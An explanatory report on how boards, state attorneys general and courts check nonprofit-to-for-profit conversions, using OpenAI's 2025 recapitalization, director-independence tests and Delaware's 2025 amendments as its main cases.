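# Boards, attorneys general and courts as checks when a nonprofit AI lab becomes a for-profit company

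## What a conversion does and who can stop it

A conversion is a transaction that moves a charity's business, or control of that business, into a company that can pay profits to owners. Many American hospitals and health insurers converted in the 1990s. In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, completed a newer kind of conversion, in which the nonprofit at its head exchanged its claim to all profits above a cap for shares in a successor company and kept the power to appoint that company's directors. The public relies mainly on three bodies to protect its interest in such a deal: the charity's own board, the state attorney general (a state's chief law officer, who also supervises charities) and the courts. The federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) plays a smaller part.

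### A corporation without owners

If the directors of an ordinary company sell it for too little, the shareholders lose money, and they can sue or vote the directors out. A nonprofit has no shareholders to do this. It may earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it may not give the surplus to the people who control it. Economists call this rule the nondistribution constraint.

OpenAI's founding papers follow this pattern. The nonprofit attached its Delaware certificate of incorporation and its bylaws to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's attorney general. Under the certificate, dated 8 December 2015, the corporation has no stock, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes, and no director, officer or private person may profit from its income or assets. If it dissolves, whatever remains goes to another charity or to a government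 for public use. Under the bylaws, the directors are the only members, and the members elect and remove directors and vote on any sale of substantially all the assets. In a business corporation, shareholders hold that vote and can reject a sale the board has approved, but at OpenAI the same people, at most seven under those bylaws, would vote first as directors and again as members.

The lack of shareholders also removes the threat of a takeover. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by the law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, argues that this insulation lets managers stay with the purpose for longer but leaves nobody to discipline them for running the organisation badly. It suggests that a clear and specific purpose can partly replace shareholder discipline, because employees and other stakeholders can hold the organisation to it. That substitute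 is weakest in a conversion. Employees who hold a share of the profits, as OpenAI's did from 2019, stand to gain if the purpose gives way to profit, as do investors and buyers. The loss falls on the charity's beneficiaries, who have no shares and usually no right to sue. In OpenAI's case the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

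### What the directors owe

Directors' legal duties matter a great deal because a nonprofit has no owners to watch over them. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, by reading the valuation, questioning the advisers and taking the time the decision needs. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interest ahead of their own and anyone else's, so a director who would receive shares in the new company has a conflict. Fidelity to purpose, which older books call the duty of obedience and some lawyers treat as part of loyalty, requires them to use the charity's property for the purpose in its founding documents and not for another purpose, even a worthy one.

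Delaware law requires stricter fidelity to a charity's purpose than federal tax law does. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) cites Delaware case law under which a charity's general assets must stay devoted to that charity's own purposes, while the IRS generally accepts any valid charitable purpose. If a charity devoted to safe AI sells its laboratory at full price and spends the money on hospitals, its directors may have failed the charity even if they were careful and had no conflicts of interest, and even if the IRS does not object.

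Critics made much the same argument against OpenAI. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by law scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, opposed a plan to move control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of the charity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The signatories argued that the charity's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, and that control over its development serves that purpose in a way that money may not. OpenAI's lawyers relied on the same duty in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), arguing that without far more capital the organisation would fall behind companies that have no charitable mission, and would then have little influence over AGI. A market price can't settle that disagreement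 because it calls for judgement about the mission, which the law leaves first to the directors.

### Four forms of conversion

In the simplest form of conversion, an **asset sale**, the charity sells its business to a company at fair market value and keeps the proceeds or passes them to another charity. In a **statutory change of form**, the charity itself becomes a business corporation by changing its governing documents. The paperwork is fairly easy in Delaware because, as Aprill and colleagues note, the state has no separate nonprofit corporation act and forms charities under its business corporation law. But the assets the charity already holds remain dedicated to charity, so somebody has to set their value aside.

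In a **transfer into a subsidiary**, the charity creates a company, moves its business into it, takes an ownership interest in return and invites outsiders to invest. On paper the charity loses nothing, because its interest is worth as much as the laboratory it gave up. Federal tax law allows this as long as the charity stays in control. In *St. David's Health Care Systems*, a 2003 case that Aprill and colleagues discuss, a nonprofit had put all its hospital assets into a partnership with a for-profit company. The appeals court wrote that it would presume a charitable purpose where the nonprofit "retains control".

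The last form is a **recapitalization**, in which the subsidiary replaces its existing ownership interests with new ones. The charity may end up with a smaller share, a weaker claim on profits or fewer votes, even though it has sold nothing.

Transfers into subsidiaries and recapitalizations can escape rules that legislators wrote with sales in mind. Those rules take effect on particular events, such as a sale of substantially all the assets, and a charity that proceeds in two steps may never trigger them. OpenAI's lawyers set out the reasoning in their letter to California's attorney general of 15 May 2025:

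1. In 2019 the nonprofit exchanged assets for equity in its subsidiary at fair market value, on an independent valuation that its board had sought. Since then its charitable assets have consisted principally of that equity.
2. The nonprofit would now exchange this equity for equity in a new company and keep control, so the recapitalization "is not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind".
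3. Without a change of control, the critics had no ground to demand a valuation that assumed one, and Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit in February 2025 had no relevance.
4. The California statute that critics cited from the health conversions of the 1990s, section 5914 of the Corporations Code, covers only nonprofits that operate or control a health facility.

The fourth step looks sound, because the statute does have that limit. The second step depends on defining "conversion" narrowly, as the charity itself turning into a business. OpenAI was right that this would not happen, but a charity can give up something valuable without selling it, and the plan did end the nonprofit's claim to everything above the profit cap.

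The attorney general also had authority over the deal despite its form. The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) rests on a general supervision statute, which makes the attorney general primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets in any type of transaction. A charity that uses the newer forms does avoid the fixed procedure of a law like section 5914, under which a deal cannot go ahead until the attorney general consents. Without that procedure, much depends on how far the attorney general chooses to press.

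The gap extends beyond one statute. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg (2026) compare American law with European and British law. They find that the United States restricts business ownership by private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor or a small group. A foundation that holds more than 20 percent of a company and does not sell the excess in time faces a tax of up to 200 percent on that excess. Other nonprofits may control a business with few safeguards against the influence of its outside investors, and OpenAI's nonprofit, a public charity, was free to do so.

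### OpenAI from 2015 to closing

In December 2015, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit. Its first stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology and to release that technology openly "when applicable", all for no one's private gain. When it applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the IRS that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", as Thalia Beaty (2024) reported for the Associated Press. California required charities to register within thirty days of receiving assets. OpenAI's registration form says it first received assets on 7 January 2016, and the attorney general's office stamped the form on 28 August 2017.

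OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit then moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed, and all its employees, into the for-profit, according to a federal court's 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. OpenAI testified in the case that the caps totalled more than $250 billion, which investors and employees would have to receive before the nonprofit received any of the residual profit.

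This was the decisive transfer, and it drew little outside scrutiny. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in 2025 that the organisation had announced the change publicly and reported it to California's attorney general. The report they cite is dated 30 November 2020, more than twenty months after the announcement and after Microsoft had invested $1 billion.

**2019 to 2024.** The nonprofit kept control of the business, which a subsidiary now ran. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI's *2023 IRS 990* (2024), the nonprofit's federal tax return, reports gross receipts of $5,363,248. Almost all of the charity's wealth now lay in its right to govern the subsidiary and its claim on distant profits. The court's order in *Musk v. Altman* describes plans that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022, partly aimed at removing the nonprofit "from formal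 control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit risk is the risk under tax law that a charity serves private interests too much. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their control to dismiss Altman, but they reversed the decision within five days.

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests (OpenAI, 2024). The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Investors' terms were part of the reason for the plan. Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the Japanese group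 SoftBank had made new funding conditional on an end to the capped structure.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended nonprofit control, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates (OpenAI, 2025). It still planned to remove the profit cap. Altman told employees, "This is not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler." O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported that the board's chair, Bret Taylor, expected the same people to sit on the nonprofit and for-profit boards at first.

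OpenAI notified California of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025 and signed an agreement with the state's attorney general dated 27 October. On 28 October, Delaware's attorney general announced that she would not object, also with conditions, and the recapitalization closed. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor announced that the nonprofit was now called the OpenAI Foundation and held a stake then worth about $130 billion in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC.

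Scholars differ on how much the charity gave up. Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 structure largely repeats that of 2019, because a self-appointing nonprofit board still chooses every director of the business. They note some loosening, since the other shareholders can remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, and those directors must weigh profit alongside the mission except on safety and security matters. Eldar and Ørberg see a shift from a nonprofit that controls a company to steer its conduct toward one that owns shares to fund good works. In its *November update*, Not for Private Gain says the final deal restored oversight by the attorneys general, which the December plan would have ended, but that the nonprofit will no longer govern AGI once somebody develops it. These accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because the Foundation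 kept the power of appointment but gave up direct management and the claim to profits above the cap.

### Who can block what

Aprill and colleagues were pessimistic about enforcement in January 2024, before OpenAI had published any plan to convert. They described Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" toward nonprofits and regulators' budgets as depleted. They thought California's attorney general might protect assets in that state, but that only Delaware had authority over the board's composition. Private suits looked equally unpromising because Delaware lets only a charity's members sue on its behalf, and an OpenAI director who leaves the board immediately stops being a member. The two attorneys general later did more than this forecast suggested, but enforcement still depends on regulators' budgets and willingness to act, and the limits on private suits remain.

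| Body | What it can block | When it acts | What it depends on the others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's board | Any transfer of the charity's assets or control rights, by voting no | Before the charity signs | The attorney general and the courts, to hold directors to their duties when the board has conflicts |
| State attorney general | A deal that diverts charitable assets or breaches the directors' duties, by objecting, setting conditions or suing | Ideally between the board's plan and closing; in 2019, OpenAI's report came after the transfer | The board, for notice and information; the courts, for an order if the charity resists |
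| Courts | A deal that breaches the directors' duties or a charitable trust; a judge can halt it or order a remedy | Only once somebody files a case, sometimes years later | The attorney general, or another party with standing (the legal right to bring the claim) |
| IRS | Not the deal itself; it can withdraw the charity's tax exemption | Usually afterwards, on the basis of annual returns | The board, for accurate returns; the state, to enforce the charity's particular purpose |

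## How to test whether a director is independent

The charity's board votes first on a conversion, so the first thing to judge is whether its directors are free to put the charity's interest ahead of everyone else's. American law has no single test for this. Status rules classify directors by facts that don't depend on what the board is voting on, such as whether the charity employs them. Interest tests depend on what a director would gain from a particular deal. Judges, especially in Delaware, also examine a director's ties to other people who would gain from it.

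A hypothetical director, Marsh, shows how much the results of independence tests can differ. She sits on the board of a Delaware charity that operates in California and controls an AI lab through a company. She has no equity in the lab, and the charity pays her only a reasonable director's fee. But she owns 8 percent of the firm that supplies the lab's chips, a stake worth $600 million that makes up most of her wealth. She neither works for the supplier nor sits on its board. The lab company paid the supplier $400 million last year, 4 percent of the supplier's $10 billion revenue. Marsh and the lab's chief executive have been close friends for 25 years. Her board must now vote on a recapitalization that would bring in $20 billion from investors and give the chief executive shares in the lab for the first time.

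### Status rules

Most charities with gross receipts of $200,000 or more file Form 990, a public annual return on which they report how many of their voting directors are independent. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025), a director counts as independent only if four conditions held all year:

1. Neither the charity nor a related organisation, such as a subsidiary, paid the director as an officer or employee. Nor did an outsider pay the director for services to them, if the charity must report that pay.
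2. The director received no more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor.
3. Neither the director nor a family member took part in a transaction that the charity must report on Schedule L, the form's list of dealings with insiders.
4. Neither of them took part in a transaction of that type and size with a related organisation.

The instructions for IRS Form 990 give the example of a director whose law firm bills the charity $120,000. A partner who owns more than 35 percent of the firm is not independent, but an associate can be. A donor can be independent regardless of how much he or she gives. A charity may not substitute its own definition, according to the IRS's guidance page *Form 990 Part VI*.

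The California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5227* allows "interested persons" to hold no more than 49 percent of a board's seats. An interested person is anyone the corporation has paid for services in the past twelve months, apart from reasonable pay for serving as a director, or a close relative of such a person. The text refers only to pay from "the corporation", so a director on a subsidiary's payroll appears to fall outside the definition. If a board exceeds the limit, a court can remove directors or order the election of more, but it cannot use this section to undo any transaction the board approved. The state where a corporation is incorporated ordinarily governs its internal affairs, so for a Delaware charity the California limit is mainly a useful comparison.

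The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 102* defines independence more fully. An independent director has not worked for the charity or an affiliate in the last three years, and has not received more than $10,000 in direct compensation from either in any of the last three fiscal years. The definition also excludes people with links to the outside auditor, and anyone who works for, or has a "substantial financial interest" in, an organisation whose dealings with the charity exceed a set limit. The limit is $100,000 if that organisation's revenue is $10 million or more.

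Stock exchanges apply comparable rules to business companies. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE, 2026) requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent. It disqualifies anyone who has received more than $120,000 in direct compensation from the company in any twelve-month period within the last three years, apart from board fees and some deferred pay. It also disqualifies a current employee of another company whose payments to or from the listed company exceed $1 million or 2 percent of that other company's revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq's limit for such payments is $200,000 or 5 percent of the recipient's revenue, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?*. Even when a director meets these limits, both exchanges require the board to find that he or she has no material relationship with the company.

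Marsh's results, if each rule applied to her charity, would be as follows.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IRS, Form 990 | Independent | Her 8 percent stake is far below the 35 percent ownership line, and friendship does not count |
| California Legislature, section 5227 | Not an interested person | The charity pays her nothing beyond a director's fee |
| New York State Legislature, section 102 | Probably not independent | She has a large stake in a supplier that received far more than $100,000 |
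| NYSE | No automatic bar | Payments exceed the 2 percent line ($200 million), but that rule covers the supplier's employees, not its shareholders |
| Nasdaq | No automatic bar | Payments fall below the 5 percent line ($500 million) |

Even the New York result is open to argument. The definition covers suppliers to an affiliate as well as to the charity, but the threshold refers to "the amount paid by the corporation". If the lab company buys all the chips, Marsh's lawyer could argue that the charity itself has paid the supplier nothing. A judge who considered the section's purpose would probably reject that argument, because otherwise the legislature would have had little reason to mention affiliates.

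At a listed company, the board would have to consider Marsh's shareholding when deciding whether she had a material relationship. Under the exchange's commentary, owning even a lot of stock does not by itself prevent a director from being independent, but this refers to stock in the listed company. The exchange allows it because it wants directors who are independent of management, and a director who owns shares has good reason to watch management closely. A stake in a supplier gives Marsh a different incentive, because she gains when the lab pays more for chips.

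Governments and exchanges use status rules because they are easy to apply and hard to manipulate. The rules can show that most of a board's members do not depend on the charity for a salary. But the IRS and California rules do not consider Marsh's $600 million, so passing them is very weak evidence that she is independent on the recapitalization. The rules can also disqualify a director who has no stake in a decision. A director with a part-time job at a subsidiary fails the IRS definition for the whole year, even for a vote on grants to local schools that does not affect that director. The IRS notes in the Form 990 instructions that its definition of independence differs from the conflict-of-interest standard it uses for particular transactions.

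### A personal stake in the deal

California's self-dealing rule, *Corporations Code Section 5233*, treats a director as "interested" if the charity is a party to a transaction and the director has a material financial interest in it. The section sets no dollar figure for "material". It does not cover directors' pay, benefits that a director receives in good faith as one of the people a charitable programme serves, or transactions that the director did not know about and that are worth no more than $100,000 or 1 percent of the previous year's gross receipts, whichever is less. A deal involving an interested director can still stand if it was fair and the other directors approved it properly. If nobody has filed a written notice of a self-dealing transaction, the attorney general has ten years to sue over it.

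Delaware's judges developed a similar test for business companies. A director is interested if he or she stands on both sides of the deal or expects a personal financial benefit that the shareholders will not share equally. In *Orman v. Cullman* (2002), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for corporate disputes, explained that such a benefit normally has to be material to the particular director, meaning large enough, given that person's finances, to make a disinterested judgement improbable. A fee of $50,000 might sway a retired teacher but not a billionaire. The equal-sharing part of the test does not apply to a charity, because a charity has no shareholders.

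The Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) shows how a charity's directors can have a personal interest in a transaction. The Kirby family's charitable foundation had 80 percent of its assets in shares of a company called Alleghany, and federal tax law required it to sell most of them. In 1985 it swapped about 1.1 million of the shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors personally held large blocks of Alleghany stock, one of them chaired Alleghany, and another sat on its board. The court called the swap "the virtual paradigm" of an interested transaction, but found the terms fair and let the deal stand.

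Marsh is further from the deal than the Kirbys were, because the chip supplier is not a party to the recapitalization. Her gain depends on how the lab spends the money. If it spends $5 billion of the $20 billion with her supplier, and the supplier keeps 30 percent as profit, the supplier earns $1.5 billion. Marsh's 8 percent share of that is $120 million, a fifth of the present value of her stake. That is material to her by any ordinary measure, even though she owns no equity in the lab.

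Her lawyer could reasonably answer that the lab might choose another supplier. Rival labs might also buy the same chips if the recapitalization failed, in which case the vote would make little difference to her wealth. But if the investors' agreement commits the lab to buy from her supplier, or if the supplier is one of the investors, her benefit is hardly speculative. If the lab has no purchase plans and the supplier already sells every chip it can make, the vote may have little effect on her finances. To find out whether Marsh is disinterested, the board has to check the supply contracts and the supplier's order book, neither of which appears on the kind of status questionnaire that the IRS recommends.

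### Friendship, gratitude and shared institutions

A director who would gain nothing from a deal may still be unable to refuse someone who would. In Marsh's case, that person is the chief executive, who will receive shares if the recapitalization goes through.

Most Delaware law on such ties comes from derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues in the company's name, usually over wrongs by its directors or officers. The shareholder must normally first ask the board to bring the claim. A court excuses that step if the shareholder alleges specific facts that create reasonable doubt that at least half the directors could consider the request impartially. Judges therefore decide, director by director, which relationships matter.

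Delaware courts long gave most weight to jobs, fees and family when judging whether a director was independent. *In re Oracle* (2003) showed that other ties could count. Shareholders had accused Larry Ellison, the chief executive of the software company Oracle, and three other directors of selling shares on inside information. The board asked two new directors, both professors at Stanford University, to decide as a committee whether Oracle should pursue the claims, and the committee recommended dropping them. Neither professor depended on the defendants for money. But one defendant was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the committee members, another was a Stanford graduate and major donor, and Ellison had given money to the university and was considering much larger gifts. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine of the Court of Chancery refused to end the case because the committee had not proved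 its independence. He reasoned that people act out of friendship, collegiality and loyalty to institutions as well as for money.

Gifts are a particular risk to the independence of directors who run charities or universities. According to the law firm Morris James (2018), the Court of Chancery's decision in *Cummings v. Eden* (2018) clarified when a gift to a director's charity may be enough to make that director no longer independent of the giver.

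A year after *Oracle*, Delaware's Supreme Court gave less weight to personal ties in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004). Martha Stewart controlled about 94 percent of the votes in her media company, and a shareholder wanted to sue her on the company's behalf over the damage from her sale of shares in another company, ImClone. The complaint described outside directors as Stewart's friends, who moved in the same circles, had attended the same wedding and had known her before they joined the board. The court presumed that directors were independent and held that these ties were not enough to overcome that presumption. The shareholder had to allege facts from which the court could infer that a director would rather risk his or her reputation than the relationship with Stewart.

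In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court found reason to doubt the independence of three directors of the games company Zynga. They would have had to consider suing Mark Pincus, who controlled the company, after he and other insiders sold about $236 million of stock shortly before the price fell. One director and her husband co-owned a private plane with Pincus, and the majority inferred that they were very close to him because few people otherwise share such an expensive and personal asset. Two other directors were partners in a venture capital firm that had invested in Zynga and in a company co-founded by Pincus's wife. Zynga's own board had not classed these two as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court treated this as significant evidence that they were not. Failing a status rule like Nasdaq's can therefore be stronger evidence than passing it, because companies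 have a strong incentive to class their directors as independent if they can.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted a director's independence because he had reason to be grateful to the family that led the company. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that the Kruse family had led for generations, and a shareholder sued the directors and executives. The trial judge dismissed the case because the shareholder needed to raise doubts about one more director's independence. The Supreme Court disagreed about W. J. Rankin, Blue Bell's retired chief financial officer. The chief executive's father had given Rankin his start at the company, where he worked for 28 years, and the family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 for a college building in Rankin's name. The trial judge had relied on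 a past vote in which Rankin opposed the chief executive. The Supreme Court thought that vote, which was on a governance question, showed little about whether Rankin could decide to sue a member of the family.

Friendship and obligation count for more in *Sandys* and *Marchand* than they did in *Beam*. The change is less steady than it may look, though, because *Oracle* came before *Beam*. Those two cases differ partly because of the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to prove that it was independent, whereas Beam had to allege facts that overcame a presumption of independence, and she had not first used her right as a shareholder to inspect the company's records. *Sandys* and *Marchand* also decided only whether the complaints could go forward, not whether any director had in fact favoured a friend.

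Under these precedents, 25 years of friendship would help a challenger argue that Marsh isn't independent, but might not be enough alone. In *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a friendship of about fifty years and gave weight to the director's job at a company over which his friend had substantial influence. The court insisted on considering such facts together, and together the facts about Marsh cast more doubt on her independence than each does separately. Her friend runs a lab that pays her supplier $400 million a year and could take its business elsewhere, so she might lose money as well as the friendship if she voted against his shares. Her case would be close to *Sandys* if the two jointly owned a holiday house, and closer to *Marchand* if he had given her the job that made her career.

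### Directors who sit on both boards

A dual director sits on both the nonprofit's board and the company's board. A dual director can face a conflict even without owning shares or having friends involved in the deal, because the director owes full loyalty to each board.

The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned 50.5 percent of UOP, bought out the other shareholders for $21 a share. Two Signal executives who sat on both boards had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment. Paying $24 instead of $21 would have lowered Signal's expected return only from 15.7 to 15.5 percent, while giving UOP's minority shareholders over $17 million more. UOP's outside directors never saw the study. The court held that a person who sits on two boards owes undiluted loyalty to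 both companies. Because the two men had helped the buyer set its price while serving on the seller's board, they had to either disclose what they knew or stay out of the matter entirely.

The rule matters a great deal when a charity and outside investors are dividing up ownership of a company, because every extra percentage point of equity for the charity comes from somebody else. A dual director may know the largest share for the charity that the investors would accept, and the charity's negotiators need that information. The rule matters little where a parent owns all of a subsidiary, because the two then have the same financial interest.

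Other rules are much more lenient about dual service. The IRS's Form 990 instructions don't count competing duties to two organisations as a conflict of interest unless the director also has a material financial interest. A charity can therefore report that it has a conflict policy even if the policy ignores dual directors. California's *Corporations Code section 5234* protects a transaction between two corporations from challenge over a shared director if the board knows the material facts and approves the deal in good faith, with enough votes not counting the shared director's. That director can't supply the deciding vote under this rule, but can still steer the discussion or keep quiet about a study like Signal's.

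### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In March 2025, between OpenAI's first restructuring plan and the final one, Delaware rewrote section 144 of its corporation law. The old section mainly kept a deal from being void or voidable merely because a director had a conflict, and courts still judged the directors' conduct separately. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) also bars courts from awarding damages against a director or officer, or granting other relief, over the conflict if informed, disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.

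The legislature defined "disinterested director" because so much now depends on the term. The director must not be a party to the deal, have a material interest in it, or have a material relationship with a person who has a material interest in it. A material interest is an actual or potential benefit, including an avoided loss, that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. It does not include benefits that go to the corporation or its stockholders generally. A material relationship may be "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other", again if it would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. The definition therefore covers both a stake in the deal and a tie to someone with a stake, which lawyers usually treat separately.

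The definition covers Marsh's possible $120 million because a potential benefit is enough. Her friendship falls under "other", and a judge would have to decide whether it was strong enough, with cases like *Beam* and *Marchand* as the obvious guides. It is harder to say whether the definition covers a dual director. The other company has a material interest in the deal, and a seat on its board is a professional relationship, but the statute also requires a finding that the seat would impair the director's objectivity. *Weinberger* treated the two loyalties as a conflict without such a finding.

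The legislature also gave status rules a new role in judging individual votes at listed companies. If the board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, the law presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, notes that the presumption holds even if an interested person put the director on the board. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can rebut it. At a listed company, Marsh could therefore be presumed disinterested, because she is a shareholder of the supplier and not its employee. A challenger would probably have the facts to rebut the presumption, but only after finding out about her stake and the supply contracts.

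The amendments soon faced a constitutional challenge. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* recounts that Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, had sued over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling stockholder. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The court answered two questions, which Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* sets out. It held that the legislature had not unconstitutionally stripped the Court of Chancery of its powers, and that the legislature could apply the new rules to claims that had already arisen. The amendments therefore also cover earlier transactions, unless a lawsuit over them was pending or complete by 17 February 2025.

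Clearway has stockholders, so the case did not settle how the amendments work in a charity. That depends on section 114 of the Delaware Code, which adapts the corporation law for corporations without stock. It replaces "stockholders" with "members" and "directors" with members of the governing body. It also excludes nonprofits from certain provisions, but the only part of section 144 it excludes them from is the paragraph on approval by a stockholder vote. The protection for deals that disinterested directors approve, and its related definitions, therefore appear to apply to a charity's board. The presumption for listed companies does not, since a charity has no listed stock, so Marsh would have to qualify as disinterested on the facts.

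Substituting "members" for "stockholders" creates a problem in charities whose only members are their directors, as was the case at OpenAI under its early bylaws. Read literally, the definition of a material interest would exclude a benefit that went to all the directors alike, because it would go to "the members generally". A court would be very unlikely to accept this reading, given the nondistribution constraint. But the legislature wrote the 2025 definitions with stockholders in mind, so judges will have to fit them to charities case by case.

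The amendments also leave an attorney general with arguments unrelated to conflicts. Section 144 limits claims that arise from a director's interest or relationships, but it does not obviously affect a claim that the board used charitable assets for the wrong purpose. The Delaware General Assembly also preserved claims for equitable relief where a board approved a deal in breach of the corporation's certificate or bylaws, or where the deal violates a governmental authority's order or an agreement with that authority. That wording seems to cover the conditions that attorneys general attach when they let a conversion proceed.

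All of these tests depend on somebody learning the facts. The same 2025 act narrowed the records that stockholders can inspect, though those records include directors' independence questionnaires. In a nonprofit, the right to inspect belongs to the members. Where the directors are the only members, no outsider can use that right to find out about Marsh's chip shares or her friendship, so the attorney general would have to ask.

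## OpenAI's board measured against the tests

OpenAI wrote a conflict rule for the nonprofit's directors in March 2019, when it set up the capped-profit partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the partnership's investors and employees might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts to them.

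Under the rule, a director with any stake in the partnership, however small, lost the vote. But the published rule did not apply to a director who owned a company that sold chips or electricity to OpenAI, bought its models or competed with it. It did not cover salaries either, and three of the eight directors at the time, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked for the partnership.

Brockman testified in *Musk v. Altman* that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Under the 2019 rule, a director with such a stake could not vote on payouts. Altman has no direct stake. He confirmed in court that he holds an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman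 Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Unless the rule covered that indirect stake, Altman could vote on everything, regardless of his other investments.

It is also unclear how the rule applied to Reid Hoffman, a director whose charitable foundation was one of the partnership's first investors. Hoffman could not keep the foundation's returns, but a judge who followed *Oracle* might still ask whether his loyalty to the foundation affected his vote. The rule did not cover personal ties. Shivon Zilis, another 2019 director, is the mother of four of Elon Musk's children and kept Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk had left the board in February 2018.

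Weiss (2026), a law review article, argues that profit caps are often easy to get around when equity holders can benefit "through indirect channels". A conflict rule that covers only equity has a similar weakness, because a director who owns no shares in a company can still profit from its purchases.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit board's six members (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes the statement in a letter to California's attorney general.

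The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion by then, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The dispute endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so many of the signatories probably had money at stake.

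Altman returned as chief executive within five days. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Bret Taylor joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Microsoft received a non-voting seat (Laird, 2023, *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*). In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of Instacart. Summers and Simo have since left. D'Angelo is the only current director who voted to dismiss Altman.

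Some critics concluded that the nonprofit had little control in practice. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's return to an "irreplaceable labor force" and to Microsoft, a powerful investor and supplier. It suggests that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments. Public Citizen asked the attorney general to consider whether the for-profit company had come to control the nonprofit.

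Altman says the board made a mistake and then corrected it. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and that he had not tried to deceive the directors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated under the deal that brought him back, concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". Former directors disagreed at the trial, testifying that they had acted out of concern about his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, Bloomberg Government reported.

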